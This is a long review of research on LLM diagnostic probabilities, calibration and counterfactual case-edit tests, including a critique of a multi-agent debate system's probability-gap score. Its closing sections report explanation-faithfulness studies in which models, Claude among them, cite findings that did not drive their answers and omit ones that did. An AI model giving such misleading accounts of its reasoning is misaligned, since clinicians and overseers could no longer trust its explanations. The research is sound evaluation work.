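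Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* that a model can be perfectly consistent across runs and still be systematically wrong if every run shares the same bias or lacks the same piece of evidence.

### A test on 660 hospital patients

Gao and colleagues tested such numbers against the records of 660 patients at a large American medical centre. Physicians had reviewed the charts and found that 43% of the patients had sepsis, 16% an arrhythmia (an abnormal heart rhythm) and 11% congestive heart failure. The input was a long sentence listing the patient's age, vital signs and laboratory values.

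They tried two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-chat, and read the probability in three ways:

- For the token probability, they asked whether the patient had the disease, with "A. Yes" and "B. No" as options, and normalised over the two letters.
- For the stated probability, they asked how likely the disease was and took the percentage in the reply.
- They also fed the models' internal values into XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, and trained it to predict the diagnoses.

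For comparison, they trained XGBoost on the original measurements. They scored each method by its AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher number than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 50%. The token probabilities averaged 49.9% and the stated probabilities 50.9%, so both were about as good as guessing. XGBoost did better on the original measurements for all three diseases. For sepsis, it did almost as well on the models' internal values, which suggests that the models contained useful information that their answers didn't reflect.

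The token probabilities were all between 0.323 and 0.337. Gao and colleagues don't explain why the values cluster around one third, when the probability of either of the two options could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

On this scale, the largest possible shift is 1.4 percentage points, which multiplies the odds by about 1.07. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 4 should multiply them by 4. A tester could still rank edits by how far they move the output, since a computer can measure token probabilities to many decimal places. But with an AUROC of 50%, there is no reason to think that a higher output means the disease is more likely, or that a fall is evidence against it. Stretching the scale to run from 0 to 1 would leave the AUROC at 50%, because the patients would stay in the same order.

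Calibration can look good despite these problems. A model that gave every patient the average risk would be perfectly calibrated, but editing the case would never change its answer. For sepsis, the token probabilities of both models had an average calibration error of 0.07, slightly better than the 0.09 of XGBoost on the original measurements. Almost half the patients had sepsis, so a model that always answered "about a third" would not be far off. For heart failure, which was much rarer, the error rose to 0.21 for Mistral and 0.25 for Llama.

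The models are old, and a string of laboratory values is unlike the written cases in most edit tests. The study shows that a number between 0 and 1 can fail completely as a diagnosis probability, but it is poor evidence about 2026 models.

### GPT-4 before and after a test result

An even older study makes stated probabilities look more reliable. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Adam Rodman and colleagues gave GPT-4 five short problems in October 2023 and ran each one 100 times. They asked for the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative result. Adding a test result to a case is a simple insertion edit. The table gives GPT-4's median estimates for the four problems that describe patients.

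| Disease | Before: reference | Before: GPT-4 | After a positive result: reference | After a positive result: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 72% | 46–65% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 3–9% | 8% |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 1–4% | 3% | 2–11% | 69% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% | 26% | 0–8% | 90% |

GPT-4 always raised its estimate after a positive test result, but sometimes by far too much. For cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart), its estimate rose by 66 percentage points, when a rise of at most 10 was consistent with the reference values. After a negative result for the same disease, its estimate rose from 3% to 5%, when it should have fallen.

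The clinicians' estimates were also inaccurate. After a positive result, their median estimate of the probability of breast cancer was 50%. Before the test and after a negative result, GPT-4's average error was smaller than theirs, partly because its answers varied less. The fifth problem required only arithmetic, and the correct answer was 2%. GPT-4 got it right, while the clinicians' median answer was 95%.

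The urinary case shows how the question can affect the number. The case named a urinary tract infection, but the patient had only bacteria in the urine, without symptoms. Rodman and colleagues think GPT-4 probably assumed the patient had the infection. A tester who asks "How likely is pulmonary embolism?" may be giving the model a similar hint.

### Why token probabilities do better on exam questions

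Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) judged token probabilities much more favourably in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. They gave nine models 2,522 questions from the American medical licensing exam and asked for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. They compared token probabilities with stated confidence by AUROC, the chance that a correct answer has a higher number than a wrong one. For GPT-4o, it was 0.87 with token probabilities and 0.70 with stated confidence. For Phi-3-Mini, the weakest model, it was 0.71 and 0.51. The stated confidence was nearly always above 80, whether or not the answer was right. Gu and colleagues had also found token probabilities more reliable than stated confidence, using six open models and five medical datasets.

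This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because they asked whether a patient was ill, while Bentegeac and colleagues asked whether the model's answer was correct. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of embolism and a 20% chance of each of three other diseases. If an exam asks for the most likely diagnosis, "embolism" is certainly the correct answer, and an ideal model should put nearly 100% on that option. That number correctly measures confidence in the answer, but it is nearly 60 points higher than the patient's probability of having an embolism.

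Now suppose an edit lowers the chance of embolism to 31% and raises each of the other diagnoses to 23%. Embolism is still the most likely, so the ideal token probability stays near 100% and the shift is zero, even though the finding mattered. To measure the disease probability, the tester has to ask the model for it directly.

Mondal and colleagues give an example in which the probability a model selects for a diagnosis differs from the probability it assigns to that diagnosis when completing a sentence. They told Llama 3.3 70B how common burnout, anxiety and depression were among hospital workers on surgical wards and elsewhere, and what share of staff worked on those wards. These figures imply that a worker called Sam has about a 15% probability of burnout and an 11% probability of anxiety. In a multiple-choice question about Sam's probability of anxiety, the model assigned a probability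 of 99.96% to the correct answer, 11%. But when it had to complete a sentence about what Sam was "most likely to suffer from", it assigned 99.08% to anxiety.

A number near 100% would have been reasonable if the model had picked burnout, since the sentence was meant to be completed with the most likely condition, but the model picked the wrong one. In the text that followed, it calculated both percentages correctly and still concluded that Sam most likely had anxiety. An edit test could easily give different results with the sentence than with the multiple-choice question.

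### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, so the token probability of the final answer depends on that reasoning as well as on the case. If the reasoning ends with "so this is a pulmonary embolism", the probability of the matching answer letter will be close to 1, even if it was much lower before the reasoning.

As a simplified example, suppose the reasoning favours embolism in 70% of runs before an edit and in 45% after it, and that the final token probability is 0.99 when it does and 0.01 when it doesn't. The averages over many runs are 0.70 and 0.45, which gives the expected shift of 0.25. A tester who runs each version only once will never see that number:

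| Shift from one pair of runs | How often |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48% |
| +0.98 | 38.5% |
| −0.98 | 13.5% |

The tester has to average over many runs, and the sampling error of repeated answers comes back.

Feng and colleagues measured this effect in diagnostic cases. Their 1,050 cases reveal the evidence one item at a time, and the model can wait for more or choose one of ten diagnoses. They inserted the opening of an answer after the model's reasoning and read the probability of each of the ten answer letters at that point. With reasoning switched on, the leading diagnosis in six Qwen models led by an average of more than 99 percentage points, and it was often wrong. Reasoning raised calibration error in all seven models, from 31% to 74% in Qwen3.8-27B but only from 37% to 40% in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

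Part of the rise may instead come from the timing of the measurements. With reasoning on, the models committed to a diagnosis before the evidence was sufficient in 94% or more of cases, so most of those measurements come from early in the case, when a correct answer was harder to reach.

Token probabilities can also be hard to obtain. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because their interfaces didn't return them at the time. Gu and colleagues noted that even an open model is harder to score after it has reasoned, since the answer no longer appears at a fixed place in the text. OpenAI's Decisions API avoids both difficulties by returning a probability for each listed option without writing any text, but this leaves no explanation to compare with the result of an edit.

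### Calibration of current models

Stated probabilities have become better calibrated since GPT-4. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models 2,000 medical exam questions and then asked how certain they were of each answer. The average calibration error was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.063 for GPT-5, compared with 0.127 for GPT-4o. The error also varied by subject, from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. A tester who compares probability shifts across specialties may therefore be comparing numbers that are not equally well calibrated.

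In October 2026, Madrid-García and colleagues tested newer models on diagnosis itself. Their main comparison used 52 rheumatology cases, each with 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses that included the correct one. GPT-6 Sol wrote out its probabilities, while GPT-6 Luna returned them through the Decisions API.

| | GPT-6 Sol, stated | GPT-6 Luna, returned directly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 76.9% | 63.5% |
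| Average probability of the chosen diagnosis | 81.4% | 70.3% |
| AUROC for correct against wrong answers | 0.872 | 0.876 |
| Answers with at least 90% probability | 23, all correct | 22, of which 21 correct |

Both were slightly overconfident, and the stated numbers separated right from wrong answers about as well as the directly returned ones. Token probabilities no longer seem to be better than stated ones, at least for the strongest models, although comparing two different models can't prove this. The stated probabilities from two small models run on a local computer were still of little use, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.62.

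Good calibration on one task didn't guarantee good calibration on another. Jev, a model built to choose between fixed options, was almost perfectly calibrated on rheumatology exam questions but overconfident on the diagnostic cases, where its average probability was 66% and its accuracy was 50%. Neither Boie and colleagues nor Madrid-García and colleagues tested calibration on edited cases, which are another change of task.

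## Edits scored by the change in probability

In the diagnostic system by You and colleagues, copies of a language model, called agents, edit a case and debate it. The system scores each edit by a change in probability, and the highest-scoring edits become evidence in the debate. The score resembles the probability shift but differs from it whenever an edit changes the leading diagnosis.

### From the case to the debate

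The system handles a case in seven steps:

1. One agent reads the case and picks up to five specialists from a list of 43 roles, such as cardiologist or radiologist. Another agent proposes the three most likely diagnoses.
2. For each of these diagnoses, a specialist agent picks out groups of findings that support it.
3. The specialist applies one of the six edit operations to a group and writes out the edited case.
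4. A program discards edited cases that differ too much from the original.
5. The model diagnoses each remaining edited case, and the program compares the probability of that diagnosis with the earlier one.
6. The program ranks the edits and shows the top three to the specialist, who argues for one of the three diagnoses.
7. The debate ends when at least 75% of the agents agree. If they never do, a judge agent chooses.

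The check in step 4 measures similarity in two ways. The first compares the two texts as strings of characters and gives a number from 0 to 1. The second compares their meaning. A small model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the program calculates the cosine c of the angle between the two lists, then uses (c + 1) ÷ 2 to rescale it from a range of −1 to 1 to a range of 0 to 1. An edited case passes if the string similarity is at least 0.80 and a weighted combination of the two measures is at least 0.85.

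These thresholds catch a model that has rewritten the whole case, but they can't show that it changed only the intended findings. Cases in one of the three datasets average 1,046 tokens, and at that length an edit could change several other findings and still have a string similarity of 0.80.

### The Counterfactual Probability Gap

The score in step 5 is the Counterfactual Probability Gap, or CPG:

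CPG = | P(d given C) − P(d′ given C′) |

Here C is the original case, C′ is the edited case, d is the original diagnosis, and d′ is the model's diagnosis for the edited case. You et al. describe the gap as the change in the probability of the original diagnosis, which is true if d′ and d are the same disease. If the edit changes the diagnosis, the formula subtracts the probability of one disease from the probability of another.

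Suppose a model gives embolism a probability of 0.80 before an edit, then gives pneumonia 0.80 and embolism 0.10 after it. The edit has changed the leading diagnosis and lowered the probability of embolism by 70 percentage points, but the gap between the highest probabilities before and after the edit is 0.80 − 0.80 = 0.

This can happen with a real model. Ahmed (2026), in *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?*, trained a model to choose between 24 diseases and then deleted one clause at a time from four short patient descriptions. In a description of psoriasis, a skin disease with scaly patches, deleting "dry silvery scales peeling off" lowered the probability of psoriasis from above 99.99% to 0.12%. The model switched to impetigo, a skin infection, at 99.59%. Ahmed's measure tracks the original diagnosis, so it records a fall of almost 100 percentage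 points. The gap between the model's highest probabilities before and after the deletion would be about 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. The table adds a second description, of arthritis, where deleting the swollen joints made cervical spondylosis, a neck disorder, the leading diagnosis.

| | Original diagnosis, before | Original diagnosis, after | New diagnosis, after | Fall in the original diagnosis | Gap |
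|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism (invented) | 80% | 10% | 80% | 70 points | 0 |
| Psoriasis | over 99.99% | 0.12% | 99.59% | 99.9 points | 0.4 points |
| Arthritis | 98.69% | 8.18% | 39.01% | 90.5 points | 59.7 points |

The gap is nearly zero for the psoriasis edit because the model gave the new diagnosis about the same probability as the old one. The gap is large for the arthritis edit, mostly because the model gave no replacement diagnosis a high probability. So once the diagnosis has changed, the gap depends largely on the probability the model gives the new one.

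Another problem is that the formula takes the absolute value of the change, so the score doesn't show whether the probability rose or fell. An edit that raises the probability of embolism from 0.30 to 0.60 gets the same score as one that lowers it from 0.60 to 0.30. The first edit suggests that the original finding counted against embolism, and the second suggests that it counted in favour. Yet the instructions to the specialists describe any finding that scores above 0.2 as "critical", meaning that its removal significantly reduces the probability. They describe a finding that scores between 0.1 and 0.2 as supporting, and one that scores lower as not discriminating between diagnoses.

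Convenience may explain the formula. When a model writes a diagnosis, the token probabilities of that diagnosis come with the output. Finding the old diagnosis's probability in the edited case takes another calculation, because the model didn't write that diagnosis there. But the tester needs that probability, and it is already available when the model scores a fixed list of diagnoses.

The margin that Liao and colleagues use would also show the switch, because it is computed for the same diagnosis before and after the edit. If pneumonia was the second most likely diagnosis before the edit, with a probability of 0.10, embolism's margin falls from ln(0.80 ÷ 0.10), or about 2.1, to about −2.1.

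### A partial repair

You and colleagues do have a term for edits that change the diagnosis. They calculate the similarity in meaning between the names of the old and new diagnoses, in the same way as for whole cases, and subtract it from 1. The ranking in step 6 then uses this diagnosis shift alongside the gap:

combined score = w₁ × max(CPG, w₂ × diagnosis shift) + w₃ × similarity of the two cases

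The three w's are weights. The formula takes the larger of the two terms, so an edit with a gap of zero can still rank highly if it leads to a very different diagnosis. If the cosine between "pulmonary embolism" and "pneumonia" were 0.4, their similarity would be 0.7 and the diagnosis shift would be 0.3. With w₂ at 1, the edit in the invented example would rank as if its gap were 0.3.

The repair is incomplete, partly because of the scale, on which two names with nothing in common (a cosine of zero) get a diagnosis shift of only 0.5. The shift also depends on the names of the diseases rather than the diseases themselves. "Pulmonary embolism" and "pulmonary oedema" are quite different conditions that share a word, and "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are names for the same condition that share no words.

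The diagnosis shift affects which edits the specialists see but does not change the gap. If an edit with a low gap is included because it changed the diagnosis, the specialist still sees the low gap and has instructions on what it means.

### "Important" evidence for a diagnosis at zero

The paper's worked example, run with the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, contains such an edit. The patient is a 50-year-old man whom doctors declared brain-dead eight days after an operation for bleeding in the brain. Pink froth came up his breathing tube, both lungs crackled and the X-ray showed shadowing on both sides. The correct diagnosis is neurogenic pulmonary oedema, fluid in the lungs caused by a brain injury. The other two candidates are ARDS, a severe form of lung failure with many possible causes, and TRALI, a lung injury after a blood transfusion.

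In one edit, a specialist removed the normal heart scan and the statement that nothing else explained the fluid. The diagnosis changed from ARDS to cardiogenic pulmonary oedema, which is fluid in the lungs caused by a failing heart. This change was sensible because the removed findings had ruled out the heart as the cause. But the gap was low, and the specialist concluded that the findings were "non-discriminating".

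The opposite error appears in the same example, where another edit changed the froth, the crackles and the shadowing. The printed result is TRALI at P=0.000 before the edit and ARDS at P=0.404 after it, with the comment that these findings are an important group of evidence.

The gap is 0.404, twice what the instructions require for a critical finding. But the probability of TRALI was already 0.000 and couldn't fall, so the edit can't show that these findings supported TRALI. The whole score is the probability of ARDS in the edited case. Without the probability of ARDS in the original case, nobody can tell whether the edit changed it.

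A starting probability near zero is reasonable for TRALI because the case mentions no transfusion. Gupta and Yan, in *Transfusion-related acute lung injury (TRALI)*, define the condition as new breathing failure during a transfusion or within six hours of it. The name is also long, which lowers its token probability regardless of the model's assessment of the patient. Neither explanation makes the froth and crackles important evidence for TRALI.

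A third edit in the example led the model to diagnose cardiac transplant rejection, and the probability was again printed as 0.000. The man was a possible organ donor and had received no transplant. A probability of zero seems unlikely to represent the model's confidence in an answer it had just given.

The specialists' instructions warn that probabilities are estimates and can be wrong. They also say that evidence from edits should rank above probability and that a finding with a large gap is "clinically important regardless of probability". But the gap is the difference between two of those probabilities, so it can't be more reliable than they are.

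### Were the edited findings critical?

You et al. report the changes in probability on three datasets. MIMIC-CDM-FI contains emergency patients with one of four abdominal diseases, such as appendicitis. MedCaseReasoning comes from published case reports, and ER-Reason comes from the notes of an emergency department in San Francisco. The main results are for Llama. They also report results for the much larger DeepSeek-R1, which they ran on only about 50 cases per dataset.

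| | MIMIC-CDM-FI | MedCaseReasoning | ER-Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases for Llama | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| Edits that lowered the probability, Llama | 78.8% | 85.3% | 89.5% |
| Edits that lowered the probability, DeepSeek-R1 | 77.7% | 50.4% | 57.8% |
| Operation with the largest median fall, Llama | Insert, 0.163 | Negate, 0.408 | Replace, 0.368 |
| Median fall after intensifying a finding, Llama | Minor | 0.256 | 0.287 |

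They conclude that the extracted findings were critical to the diagnosis. The percentages don't support so strong a claim, for three reasons.

The percentages cover only edits that left the model's diagnosis unchanged. You et al. excluded the others because the two probabilities would have belonged to different diseases. That is the right way to report a shift, but it leaves out the edits that overturned the diagnosis, which are the most likely to have changed a critical finding. The true effect of the edits may therefore be larger than the table suggests. The percentages also don't measure how well the gap works when the diagnosis changes.

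The specialists are instructed to extract findings that favour the diagnosis under test and to leave out findings that favour its competitors. Removing the extracted findings, whether critical or merely helpful, should usually lower the probability of that diagnosis if the model has any medical knowledge. The result is useful because it shows that the model's choice of supporting findings agrees with its own behaviour, but it can't reveal a finding that influences the model and that no specialist would think to list. For example, the specialists would probably never list "no recent travel", which Liao and colleagues found had an odd influence on a model's diagnosis.

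Finally, nobody ran control edits, changing an irrelevant detail in the same cases to see how often the probability fell anyway. It might have fallen quite often, because *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) found that the choice between repeating an old finding and adding an irrelevant statement could change which diagnosis a model submitted.

The last row of the table may show the same problem. The findings were supposed to support the diagnosis, so intensifying them, for example by making "severe pain" worse, should raise the probability of the diagnosis or leave it about the same. Instead, intensifying lowered it by a median of 0.256 in one dataset and 0.287 in another. Some findings may have become too severe for the disease. But these falls are more than half as large as the fall after negating the findings (0.408), so some of that fall may also come from the editing itself.

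The comparison between operations is also weak because the specialists chose which operation to use on which findings. If they tended to negate the main symptom and intensify a minor one, negating would score higher even if the operations were equally powerful. In MIMIC-CDM-FI, the highest-scoring operation, inserting a new finding, was also the least used, with 90 uses.

DeepSeek's results are much less favourable. In MedCaseReasoning, the probability fell after 50.4% of the edits, close to the 50% expected by chance if every edit changed the probability. You et al. attribute this to greater uncertainty in the model's original diagnoses. Rounding may also have contributed if DeepSeek's numbers were stated probabilities, since an edit would then often leave the number unchanged.

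In the debate, the specialists see only the three top-ranked edits, so none of these percentages describes what they see. The ranking favours large gaps, which means they will rarely see a finding whose removal did nothing. When the numbers are noisy, the largest few gaps will look important even if none of the findings matters much.

### What the gain in accuracy shows

You et al. tested the system with seven models, and each achieved its highest average diagnostic accuracy with it. Llama reached 39.0%, compared with 25.8% when it reasoned step by step without the system, and GPT-5 mini reached 62.1%. The system's lead over the second-best method was smaller, between 1.5 and 4.4 percentage points depending on the model, and was not statistically significant for any model.

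To find out what the edits contributed, they removed parts of the system one at a time and ran Llama on 30 cases from MedCaseReasoning. The complete system got 43.3% right. Removing case editing caused the largest drop, to 23.3%.

That is a difference of six cases out of 30. The complete system also did far better here than in the main test, where the same model got 22.7% of 100 MedCaseReasoning cases right. Either these 30 cases were unusually easy for the complete system, or it was lucky. Its score on them without the edits is almost the same as its score with the edits in the main test. You and colleagues also tried other settings for the system in this study, and accuracy mostly peaked at the settings they had chosen. If they chose those settings by looking at these 30 cases, the 43.3% is too high.

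Even if the gain is real, it shows only that the editing step helps, and that step does several things at once. It makes the model list the evidence for each of three diagnoses, gives it several altered versions of the case, and adds text to the debate. Any of these might help even if the gap measures nothing. A fairer test would keep all the edits and shuffle the scores among them. If accuracy stayed at 43.3%, the scores would not be the reason for the gain.

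The example of the brain-dead patient shows how hard it is to trace a correct answer back to the edits. The pulmonologist agent started with ARDS and ended with the right diagnosis. According to You and colleagues, it changed its answer after the brain injury and the order of events were pointed out by the neurosurgeon and by an agent called the independent clinician, whose instructions forbid it to rely on edits. In the last round, one agent gave neurogenic pulmonary oedema a probability of 0.996, while another agent running on the same model gave ARDS 0.986.

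Accuracy can also mislead in the other direction. A score could perfectly measure how much a model relies on each finding without improving the model's diagnoses. This could happen, for example, if the model relied on the wrong findings and had no better ones to use.

You et al. also asked two physicians, both co-authors, to compare 12 pairs of written explanations without knowing which method produced each one. In each pair, one explanation came from the system and the other from the same model reasoning step by step. The physicians trusted the system's explanation more in 66.7% of their judgements and the step-by-step explanation more in 16.7%. They agreed with each other on only half of the pairs. They found factual errors in 37.5% of the system's explanations, though the step-by-step explanations had more.

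This evaluation provides little evidence about the gap. The physicians read a summary written by an agent instructed to leave out the debate and write like an expert physician. They judged whether the summary was accurate, coherent and useful, but not whether the edits were sound or whether the high gaps for some findings were justified.

### Removing a symptom from inside the model

Jordan and Shetty (2025), in *Quantifying Symptom Causality in Clinical Decision Making*, also studied how much a finding changes a diagnosis, but they tried to remove a model's knowledge of chest pain instead of editing the text of the case.

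Their model was BERT, an older and much smaller language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, known as its internal representation. They used a dataset of patient records that covers 49 diseases, rewrote the records as dialogue, and marked which ones mentioned chest pain by looking for key words such as "chest". The method then has three stages:

1. A small classifier learns to tell from BERT's representation whether a record mentions chest pain. At the same time, training adjusts BERT in the opposite direction, to make the classifier's job harder. BERT also continues with its usual language exercises, so that it doesn't forget everything else.
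2. With BERT now frozen, a new final layer learns to predict a probability for each disease.
3. The altered model and an ordinary BERT both process the same 15,000 records. For each disease, the effect of chest pain is the average probability from the ordinary model minus the average from the altered one.

Jordan and Shetty call the result the textual representation-based average treatment effect, or TReATE. It was largest for bronchitis, at 0.271, followed by anaemia, at 0.208. Myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, came fourth, at 0.121, although it isn't known for causing chest pain. Jordan and Shetty suggest that such results might reveal unknown links between symptoms and diseases.

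A simpler explanation is that the forgetting didn't work. Under the method they followed, from *CausaLM* (2020), training should drive the classifier's error up. In their experiment it went down, from 0.627 to 0.53, so the classifier seems to have got better at spotting chest pain. (An error of 0.53 could also come from guessing, if about 22% of the records mentioned chest pain, because always predicting 22% would give that error.)

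The two models also seem to differ in more than how they handle chest pain. In the ordinary model, the average probability of bronchitis was only 0.082 higher for records with chest pain than for records without it. Forgetting chest pain should mainly affect the records that mention it, yet it apparently changed the average over all the records by 0.271. That could happen if the symptoms that accompany chest pain pointed strongly away from bronchitis, but training the models separately may instead have made their predictions differ in other ways.

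*CausaLM* allows for control concepts, which the model is trained to keep while it forgets the target. Jordan and Shetty left these out for simplicity. They also didn't train a model to forget an unrelated symptom, which would have shown how large an effect the extra training has by itself, so their numbers, like those for the edits in the debate system, have no baseline.

The direction of the effects is unclear too. All ten published values are positive, including the five smallest. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so if one disease loses probability, others must gain it, and some of the differences should be negative. The published values are presumably absolute values, in which case readers can't tell from the 0.271 for bronchitis whether chest pain made bronchitis more or less likely.

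The two approaches would answer different questions even if both worked perfectly. An edit test examines the model that doctors would use, one patient at a time. The forgetting method requires access to the model's internals and compares the model with a retrained copy. It avoids the awkward text that deletions can leave behind, and in principle it removes a symptom however the record words it. However, it reports an average effect across records, which doesn't describe any particular patient. If chest pain raised the probability of a disease by 20 points in half the records and lowered it by 20 points in the rest, the average effect would be zero.

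## Edits that check the model's explanation

A model usually gives reasons for its answer, and an edit test can check them. The tester lists the findings that the explanation cites, deletes each one from the case in turn and asks the question again to see whether the answer changes.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation unsound if it cites something that did not influence the answer, and incomplete if it omits something that did. Deleting the cited findings can reveal only unsound explanations. To find incomplete ones, the tester also has to delete findings that the explanation leaves out.

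### Comparing effects with mentions

Matton and colleagues delete every finding, cited or not. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 questions from MedQA, a collection of questions from the American medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient and then asks about the diagnosis, the treatment or something related. The test works like this:

1. GPT-4o lists the separate findings in the question and puts each in a category, such as symptoms or clinical tests.
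2. GPT-4o rewrites the question once per finding, so that a reader can no longer tell what that finding was, and leaves the rest alone.
3. The tested model answers the original and each rewritten version 50 times, reasoning step by step.
4. A formula compares the answers before and after each removal, which gives the effect of that finding.
5. GPT-4o reads the explanations for the original question and judges how many of them imply that the finding influenced the answer.

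This took 17,200 answers per model, which works out at ten or eleven edited versions of each question. Matton and colleagues removed medical findings instead of replacing them because they found it hard to say what a new value would imply. For example, it isn't obvious whether the answer should change if a measure of the heart's pumping falls from 35 to 30.

The formula in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If p(y) is the share of runs that gave answer y before the edit and p′(y) is the share afterwards, then

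effect = sum over all answers of p′(y) × ln(p′(y) ÷ p(y))

Suppose a model splits its answers 80% and 20% between two options, and removing a finding changes the split to 44% and 56%. The effect is 0.44 × ln(0.44 ÷ 0.80) + 0.56 × ln(0.56 ÷ 0.20), or about 0.31. A smaller change, to 64% and 36%, gives about 0.07. This number covers all the answer options at once, unlike the probability shift. It doesn't show the direction of the change, and neither does the Counterfactual Probability Gap.

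Each finding now has two numbers, its effect and the share of explanations that mention it. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two across its findings. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly mention the findings with large effects, near 0 if mentions are unrelated to effects, and negative if the explanations mention findings with small effects more often.

### Why the method pools questions

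Fifty runs is a small sample for this formula. As with odds, an answer that never appears in the original runs can make the result infinite. Even an edit that has no effect usually gets a positive score, because two sets of 50 runs rarely match exactly. When there are only two possible answers, that score averages about 0.02.

Matton and colleagues therefore estimate all the effects together in a hierarchical model, a statistical model in which the estimate for each item also draws on data from similar items. They assume that findings in the same category have effects of similar size across the dataset, though not necessarily in the same direction. If most demographic details have small effects, the hierarchical model moves an unusually large estimate of the effect of one patient's age closer to the others.

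A second hierarchical model does the same for the correlations, since most questions have fewer than ten findings. A single correlation over all the findings from all the questions can mislead. If some questions had larger effects and more mentions throughout, that correlation would be high even if the explanations ranked the findings wrongly within every question.

### Scores on the exam questions

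| Model | Faithfulness score | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the models could easily be due to chance. All three scores are probably above zero, so the explanations carry some information about what influenced the answers.

The method can produce high scores when it should. Matton and colleagues also ran it on non-medical questions, five of which had an answer stated in the text. One says which of two people stayed in the driver's seat, then asks who stayed in the car. All three models averaged 0.95 on these five. The medical edits were less reliable. A manual check of 50 found errors in 10% of them, such as traces of the removed finding or changes to another one.

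A high score also doesn't mean that the cited findings had much effect. One question describes a heart attack and asks which artery is blocked. Both GPT models always cited the scan, which shows the damaged part of the heart, and hardly ever cited anything else. GPT-3.5 scored 0.95 and GPT-4o scored 0.85. Removing the scan had an effect of 1.03 on GPT-3.5 but only 0.05 on GPT-4o. Removing the patient's age had an effect of 0.02 on GPT-4o. The score is a correlation, which depends on the pattern of the effects and not on their size, so GPT-4o scored well even though removing the scan had little effect on it.

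### The finding that Claude never mentioned

The most informative case is the 19-year-old woman with an eating disorder who collapses at cheerleading practice. The question is about the best long-term treatment, so it doesn't test diagnosis. The table shows the results for Claude.

| Finding removed | Effect | Explanations that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and oriented on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
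| Refuses fluids and meals | 0.10 | 96% |
| Age | 0.09 | 0% |
| Blood pressure and pulse | 0.07 | 100% |
| Says that she is fat | 0.07 | 100% |
| Collapsed at practice | 0.05 | 84% |
| Fluid given in the ambulance | 0.05 | 0% |
| Noted to be anorexic | 0.04 | 100% |
| Gender | 0.03 | 0% |

Claude usually chose cognitive-behavioural therapy, but it most often chose in-patient psychiatric therapy when the case left out the statement that the patient was alert and oriented. Matton and colleagues point out that this may be good medicine, because an alert patient may be less likely to need a hospital bed. But Claude's explanation is misleading, because a reader would think that her blood pressure had mattered and her mental state had not.

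An omission like this is stronger evidence than a cited finding with no effect. Redundant findings can hide an effect, as the two scan sentences did earlier, but they can't create a large one. There were no control edits, but the patient's age and gender can serve as rough substitutes. Removing them had effects of 0.09 and 0.03, well below 0.32. By the same standard, the 0.07 for her blood pressure and pulse is not evidence of influence.

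The overall score for this question, −0.27 with an interval from −0.75 to 0.22, is less informative. Calculated directly from the table, without pooling, the correlation is −0.33. Leaving out the first row changes it to +0.21, so whether the explanations look worse than useless or slightly informative depends on one of the nine findings.

Claude usually left out an important finding in another case too. A confused man has a body temperature of 32°C, and his father found the windows of his apartment open and the rooms cold. Claude was asked which of the man's drugs is the likely cause. Removing the cold apartment had an effect of 1.32, by far the largest in the case, but Claude mentioned it in only 16% of its explanations. It mentioned the physical examination in all of them, though removing that had an effect of 0.05.

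### Deleting only what the model cites

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) used a simpler test on more questions and models. They gave 150 MedQA questions to GPT-4o-mini and five open models, two of them trained for medicine. Each model wrote its reasoning, a short list of key clinical factors and an answer. The researchers then removed each factor from the question and asked again. They counted a factor as causal if the answer letter changed, and scored each question by the share of its factors that were causal.

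Only 23.3% of the cited factors changed the answer when removed. Symptoms did so least often, at 19.2%, and anatomical findings most often, at 31.8%. Bolla and colleagues advise doctors to be wary of explanations that rely on symptoms. This advice may underrate symptoms, because a case often lists several that point to the same disease, and the model can reach the same answer without any one of them.

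More surprisingly, correct answers scored 0.212 and incorrect ones 0.398. All six models showed this difference, although for OpenBioLLM, the weakest, it could be due to chance. Bolla and colleagues also asked every question ten times and measured consistency, the share of runs that gave the same answer. Consistency had a rank correlation of −0.466 with the deletion score, so deletions tended to change a model's answer less often on questions it answered more consistently.

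They conclude that a model can reach a correct answer through a shortcut, by recognising a familiar pattern and answering from it, and then write a plausible medical justification. They argue that a consistent answer may reflect "a stable shortcut" rather than stable reasoning.

They make a similar argument about agreement between models. Two models gave the same answer 81% of the time on average but shared only 8.8% of their cited factors. A single model's lists of factors overlapped about as little across repeated runs of the same question, by 3% to 13% depending on the model. The low overlap may mostly reflect differences in wording.

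### Shortcuts, spare evidence or unstable answers

The shortcut theory implies that something other than the cited findings drives the answer. A tester could check this by deleting the uncited findings, as Matton and colleagues did, or by deleting all the cited ones together. Bolla and colleagues did neither, so their only evidence for shortcuts is that deleting findings one at a time had little effect.

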